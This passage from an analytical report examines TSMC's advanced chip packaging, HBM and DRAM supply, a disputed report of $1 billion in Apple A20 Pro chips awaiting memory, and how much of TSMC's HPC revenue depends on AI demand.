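4. TSMC places the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on each interposer.
5. TSMC cuts up the interposer wafer and mounts each piece on a substrate, a larger base with contacts for the circuit board.

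However quickly TSMC makes the processor, it can't go through the fourth step until the HBM arrives. Both the processor and the HBM are delayed if the packaging lines are full.

TSMC sells no memory, but it makes the base die, or bottom layer, of some HBM stacks. Liang's *TSMC joins HBM4 arena with 5nm base chip production for memory giants* reported in July 2024 that the company was preparing to make base dies on its 5-nanometer node for HBM4, the generation after HBM3E. On TSMC's April 2026 call, Wei also listed base dies among the uses of the 3-nanometer node. TSMC can therefore make a base die, send it to another company to have memory stacked on it, and get the finished stack back for packaging.

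TSMC thus earns some money from the memory makers' shift toward data centers, which also leaves phone makers short of DRAM. Base dies also take up N3 wafers that phone and AI customers want. TSMC's managers gave no revenue figure for base dies in January or July.

AI packages are also getting bigger. Engineers measure them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, about 860 square millimeters. According to 张's translation, Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing five-reticle packages with very good yields, and that he believed no other company could do so. TSMC is developing packages of nine and 14 reticles.

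Bigger packages use up packaging capacity faster. By area alone, a standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for at most 16 interposers that are five times the reticle size, but only five that are 14 times the reticle size. The actual numbers are lower because rectangles do not fit neatly into a circle. TSMC is therefore also working on CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. In April Wei said the company was building a pilot line and expected production a couple of years later, too late to help in 2026 or 2027.

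### How DRAM joins a phone processor

For about a decade, TSMC packaged Apple's iPhone processors with a method called InFO (integrated fan-out). TechRadar's *TSMC reportedly has $1 billion of Apple chips awaiting delivery of DRAM* explains that TSMC made the processor and cut it from the wafer, and the memory went on top in a later assembly step. PhoneArena's *iPhone 18 Pro's ambitious A20 Pro chip is now causing problems* adds that stacking the two kept the package thin.

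For the A20 Pro, the processor in the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple moved to WMCM (wafer-level multi-chip module), which adapts CoWoS for phones. TSMC places the processor and the DRAM side by side while the package is still in wafer form, so it can't finish the package until it has the memory. Apple reportedly chose this method to fit in more memory and reduce delays in accessing it, which helps AI features that run on the phone.

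Completed wafers can still be stored while Apple waits for memory, so TechRadar's conclusion that Apple can no longer stockpile processors is too strong. But with WMCM, TSMC needs DRAM to finish its own part of the work, which it did not need with older packages. It would therefore see a customer's memory problem as unfinished packages in its own factory, where previously it might have learned of the problem only from smaller orders months later.

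### What packaging earns and what it costs

On TSMC's January call, Huang said packaging had supplied about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and would reach a low-teens percentage in 2026. The table converts these percentages to dollars, using 11% to 13% for "low teens".

| Year | TSMC's total revenue | Packaging share | Packaging revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $90 billion | About 8% | About $7 billion |
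| 2025 | $122 billion | Slightly over 10% | Slightly over $12 billion |
| 2026 | About $176 billion (October forecast) | Low teens (January forecast) | About $19–23 billion |

Packaging revenue grew by about 70% in 2025, roughly twice as fast as TSMC's total revenue. The 2026 estimate is less reliable because it combines forecasts made nine months apart. Huang forecast the packaging share when TSMC expected total revenue of about $159 billion, which together implied $17–21 billion from packaging. If wafer sales have since exceeded the forecast by more than packaging sales have, the share could be lower than he expected.

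Most packaging revenue must already be included in the figures for smartphones, HPC and the other platforms, because the five platforms that Huang listed for 2025 add up to 98% of revenue. Not all of it comes from AI, since TSMC also packages Apple's phone processors.

TSMC is less precise about what it spends on packaging. It planned to spend 10–20% of its 2026 capital budget on packaging, testing, mask-making (masks are the patterned plates used to print circuits) and other items combined. That was $5–11 billion under the January budget and $6–13 billion after the July increase. Huang said packaging's share of capital spending used to be about 10% or less.

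On TSMC's July call, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked how much of this money went to packaging alone and suggested that TSMC report it separately. Wei said the company could not be so specific because it moves money to wherever a bottleneck appears. Testing equipment, for example, had also run short because some customers' products needed more of it.

This is a sensible way to run factories, but it means investors can't tell how fast packaging capacity is growing. If most of the $6–13 billion went into testers and masks, packaging could stay in short supply for years despite record spending. Still, the 13 factories TSMC plans in Taiwan over the next several years include packaging plants, and in January it was already applying for permits to start building its first packaging plant in Arizona.

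### Packaging as a limit on AI sales

In July, Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked how TSMC would respond to EMIB-T, an Intel packaging method that was winning customers. EMIB connects neighboring chips with small silicon bridges set into the substrate, so it doesn't need a large interposer. Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". He welcomed rival packagers because they would help TSMC sell more wafers, which make up most of its business.

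Wei's reasoning is that TSMC can sell more wafers if another company packages the chips. Suppose an AI customer wants $100 million of processors and would pay TSMC another $30 million to package them, but TSMC's packaging lines are full. If Intel packages them, TSMC gains $100 million in wafer sales and gives up $30 million that it could not have earned yet.

The packaging shortage limits how easily TSMC can replace lost phone orders. Even an AI customer with a finished N3 design and enough HBM cannot use a phone maker's canceled wafers if nobody can package the chips. The extra capacity from rival packagers therefore makes those wafers easier to resell. The problem is smaller for chips that do not need this kind of packaging, such as simpler processors for servers or PCs.

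Wei's remark is also indirect evidence about memory. If packaging was the tightest step for AI chips in July, extra HBM would not have raised their output much, so HBM was probably not the main limit on TSMC's AI sales. Individual customers may have had different problems.

Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether a rival could use packaging to enter TSMC's wafer business. Wei said the two businesses were different, and that otherwise ASE, a large packaging company, would already compete with TSMC in wafers. But ASE is a poor comparison for Intel, which has its own foundry, so a customer that uses Intel for packaging gets to know a company that also wants to make its chips. Wei also said that changing foundries takes years, which is a better answer, but it only means that TSMC would lose the business slowly.

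TSMC does not intend to leave this packaging work to others permanently. The Information's headline *TSMC Develops AI Chip Packaging Tech to Counter Intel* describes an effort to compete directly, and Wei told analysts in April that TSMC leaves no business "on the table". He probably welcomes rival packagers only while TSMC is short of capacity.

### The report of Apple chips waiting for DRAM

The claim that about $1 billion of Apple's chips were stuck at TSMC comes from Tim Culpan, a journalist in Taipei who writes the newsletter Culpium. In early August 2026, his article *Apple is Scrambling for DRAM Weeks Ahead of Ultra, iPhone 18 Launch* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Apple and its suppliers were rushing to get memory and that processor wafers were waiting for packaging.

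Christoffel's *iPhone 18 Pro could have limited availability right after launch* quotes a subscriber-only passage in which Culpan wrote that he had been told A20 Pro production on the N2 node was going well, with good volume and yields. But wafers were piling up, he wrote, because TSMC did not have the DRAM to package them, leaving it with about $1 billion of Apple processors. Apple and its assemblers were still confident of meeting initial demand but worried about long waits afterward.

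Tom's Hardware's *$1 billion of iPhone 18 Pro chips 'on the shelves awaiting packaging'* and reports from several other outlets repeated the figure and credited Culpan, but added no evidence for the claim.

#### Who confirmed it and who disputed it

On Apple's earnings call on 30 July, its chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke of "very significant constraints" on supply, according to Cult of Mac. The technology site tbreak reports that Apple's chief financial officer, Kevan Parekh, expected the constraints to intensify in the quarter ending in September. Cook spoke before Culpan's report appeared, so he was not confirming the $1 billion figure.

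Cook's explanation does not fit the report well. He blamed demand that had exceeded Apple's forecasts for chips made on advanced nodes, which suggests that Apple had too few processors rather than too many. Both accounts could be true if the shortage was in older processors, for Macs or the iPhone 17, while new A20 Pro chips were held up by a lack of memory.

The main challenge came from Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers. Part of the case for the report was that TSMC's inventory had risen from 80 days in the first quarter to 87 in the second. Inventory days measure how long a company's stock would last at its current rate of sales. Kuo made three objections, as tbreak relates:

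- TSMC's inventory days also rose when it introduced its 5- and 3-nanometer nodes.
- The figure covers raw materials, spare parts and finished goods as well as unfinished chips.
- AMD, MediaTek and Qualcomm were starting production on N2 too, so the unfinished chips were not all Apple's.

He added that Apple plans its TSMC production at least three months ahead and matches it to the memory it expects to receive. Apple would have little reason to pay for processors it could not finish.

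TSMC's account supports Kuo on inventory. Huang attributed the second-quarter increase primarily to the N2 ramp. Inventory had already risen from 74 days to 80 in the first quarter, well before the iPhone launch, and he attributed that increase to the N2 ramp and strong demand for N3.

TSMC had second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion and a gross margin of 67.7%, so the goods it sold cost about $13.0 billion to make, or $143 million a day. The seven-day increase in inventory was therefore worth about $1.0 billion, the same as the value Culpan reported for Apple's chips.

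The match may be a coincidence, or the $1 billion may have come from this kind of calculation. If it did, the estimate is wrong, because it assigns the whole increase to one customer. If the figure instead came from Culpan's sources, Kuo's objections to the inventory data do not disprove it, and it may be what Apple would pay for the chips. At TSMC's average margin, chips priced at $1 billion cost about $320 million to make. They would add only about two days to inventory, too few to stand out while TSMC introduces a new node.

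The reported $1 billion would have been large but not impossible, compared with N2 revenue of about $1.0 billion in the second quarter and about $3 billion in the third. It is plausible that some A20 Pro wafers waited for DRAM, but the $1 billion figure depends on one journalist's unnamed sources, and a well-informed analyst rejects it.

#### Whether a wait costs TSMC revenue or time

Companies normally record revenue from goods when the customer takes control of them, usually on delivery. If the processors were still in TSMC's inventory, TSMC had not yet counted them as sales. A delay would then postpone the revenue, and TSMC would lose it only if Apple never took the chips or ordered fewer afterward.

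Waiting itself would cost very little. Even if the chips had cost $500 million to make, holding them for two months at 5% annual interest would cost about $4 million. TSMC had $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June.

A delay could still make one quarter look misleadingly weak or strong. TSMC's smartphone revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $9.7 billion, 2% less than a year earlier. The table shows how that comparison would change if $1 billion of revenue had not been delayed.

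| When the chips waited | Third-quarter phone revenue without the delay | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| From the second quarter into the third | $8.7 billion | −12% |
| Entirely within the third quarter | $9.7 billion | −2% |
| From the third quarter into the fourth | $10.7 billion | +8% |

The middle case seems most likely. Culpan described the stock in early August, and Apple presented the phones on 9 September, so TSMC probably delivered most of those processors before the quarter ended. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC's total revenue for the quarter exceeded the top of its forecast and that N2 rose to 8% of wafer revenue. Neither figure suggests a large backlog of N2 chips at the end of September, though strong AI sales could have hidden one.

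Kuo's account could be worse for TSMC than Culpan's. If Apple matches its processor orders to the memory it expects, a shortage leads it to order fewer wafers. No chips pile up, but TSMC loses the sale unless another customer takes the capacity. According to tbreak, Kuo accepts that the shortage had forced Apple to trim some hardware shipment plans. Wei's "no impact" claim depended on customers like Apple ordering as planned, so cuts to those plans are stronger evidence against it than a pile of wafers that TSMC eventually sells.

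#### The report about 3D DRAM

A November 2026 report that TSMC was working on 3D DRAM should also be treated as unconfirmed. The term can mean a chip with memory cells built in several layers, which would take TSMC into the memory business, or ordinary DRAM chips stacked on a processor, which would extend the packaging work it already does.

Neither would relieve the current shortage. In July Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14 (the node after N2), build the capacity and raise production. 3D DRAM might be quicker if TSMC bought the memory chips from existing makers, but then it would need the same scarce DRAM as everyone else. The report therefore has almost no bearing on TSMC's phone revenue in 2026 or 2027.

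### Data-center chips other than accelerators

Most of TSMC's HPC revenue in 2025 came from chips that TSMC does not count as AI accelerators, although analysts often treat HPC revenue as a measure of AI demand. The table uses 17% to 19% for the "high teens" share that Wei gave for accelerators on TSMC's January call.

| Category, 2025 | Share of TSMC's revenue | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| HPC platform | 58% | $71 billion |
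| AI accelerators | 17–19% | $21–23 billion |
| Rest of the HPC platform | 39–41% | $48–50 billion |
| Smartphone platform, for comparison | 29% | $35 billion |

The rest of the HPC platform was thus bigger than the whole smartphone platform. TSMC's managers did not say how much of it came from PC processors, server processors or network chips. Wei's comments are a good reason to doubt that this business would survive an AI slump.

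#### Networking chips and server processors

In January, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked about demand outside AI, including networking and general servers. Wei replied that people call these chips non-AI, "but actually they're related to AI", and that networking was still growing very strongly.

Developers train and run large AI models on many accelerators that must constantly exchange data. Scaling up means connecting more accelerators into one tightly linked system, and scaling out means joining many such systems. Both require network switches, so a cloud company that cancels an AI data center will not need the switches or the accelerators for it.

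TSMC has also begun producing COUPE, a technology that sends data between chips as light instead of electrical signals. Wei told Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna in July that AI data centers need it to save power and carry more data. He expected it to become fairly important within a few years.

On the July call, Wei said AI agents were making central processing units (CPUs) prominent again in AI data centers. Besides generating text, an agent may run a program, search a database or operate other software, and much of that work happens on a CPU. Wei said TSMC would benefit whichever CPU design became most popular, because almost all the companies that design CPUs are its customers.

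It is unclear whether TSMC will count CPUs for agents as AI accelerators. Chan mentioned agents when he asked in July about the growth forecast for AI chips, and Su included the definition of accelerators when he restated the question. Wei did not address the definition. He said only that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger", whereas in January he had forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by an average of 55% to 60% a year from 2024 to 2029. If TSMC excludes these CPUs, accelerators' share of revenue will increasingly understate its dependence on AI as companies use more agents.

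#### How much of the remainder depends on AI

Growth in 2025 suggests that AI was already driving much of TSMC's HPC revenue outside accelerators. That revenue was at least $48 billion in 2025, more than the roughly $46 billion that the entire HPC platform, including accelerators, brought in during 2024.

How much the rest of the platform grew depends on how much TSMC earned from accelerators in 2024. If accelerator revenue doubled in 2025, as the purchases of TSMC's largest customer did, it was about $11 billion in 2024, and the rest of the platform grew from about $35 billion to $49 billion, or by 40%. Yet Wei said in January that markets outside AI had seen only "a mild recovery" in 2025. Higher wafer prices and moves to newer nodes explain some of the difference, but AI-related networking and server chips probably explain much of it.

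HPC revenue has since grown even faster, reaching about $80 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But the subtraction can't be repeated without a new figure for accelerators.

PC processors are the part of the remainder least connected to AI data centers. But if expensive memory reduced their sales, growing sales of switches and server processors could hide the fall.

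The table shows how TSMC's dependence on AI in 2025 changes with the share of the remainder tied to AI. Those shares are hypothetical, and the calculation puts accelerators at 18% of revenue and the remainder at 40%.

| Share of the remainder tied to AI | AI-related share of total revenue | Revenue lost if AI orders fell by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | $6.6 billion |
| 25% | 28% | $10.3 billion |
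| 50% | 38% | $14.0 billion |
| 75% | 48% | $17.6 billion |

An investor who considered only accelerators would expect the loss in the first row. If half the remainder also depends on AI, the loss would be more than twice as large, equal to about 40% of TSMC's smartphone revenue that year.
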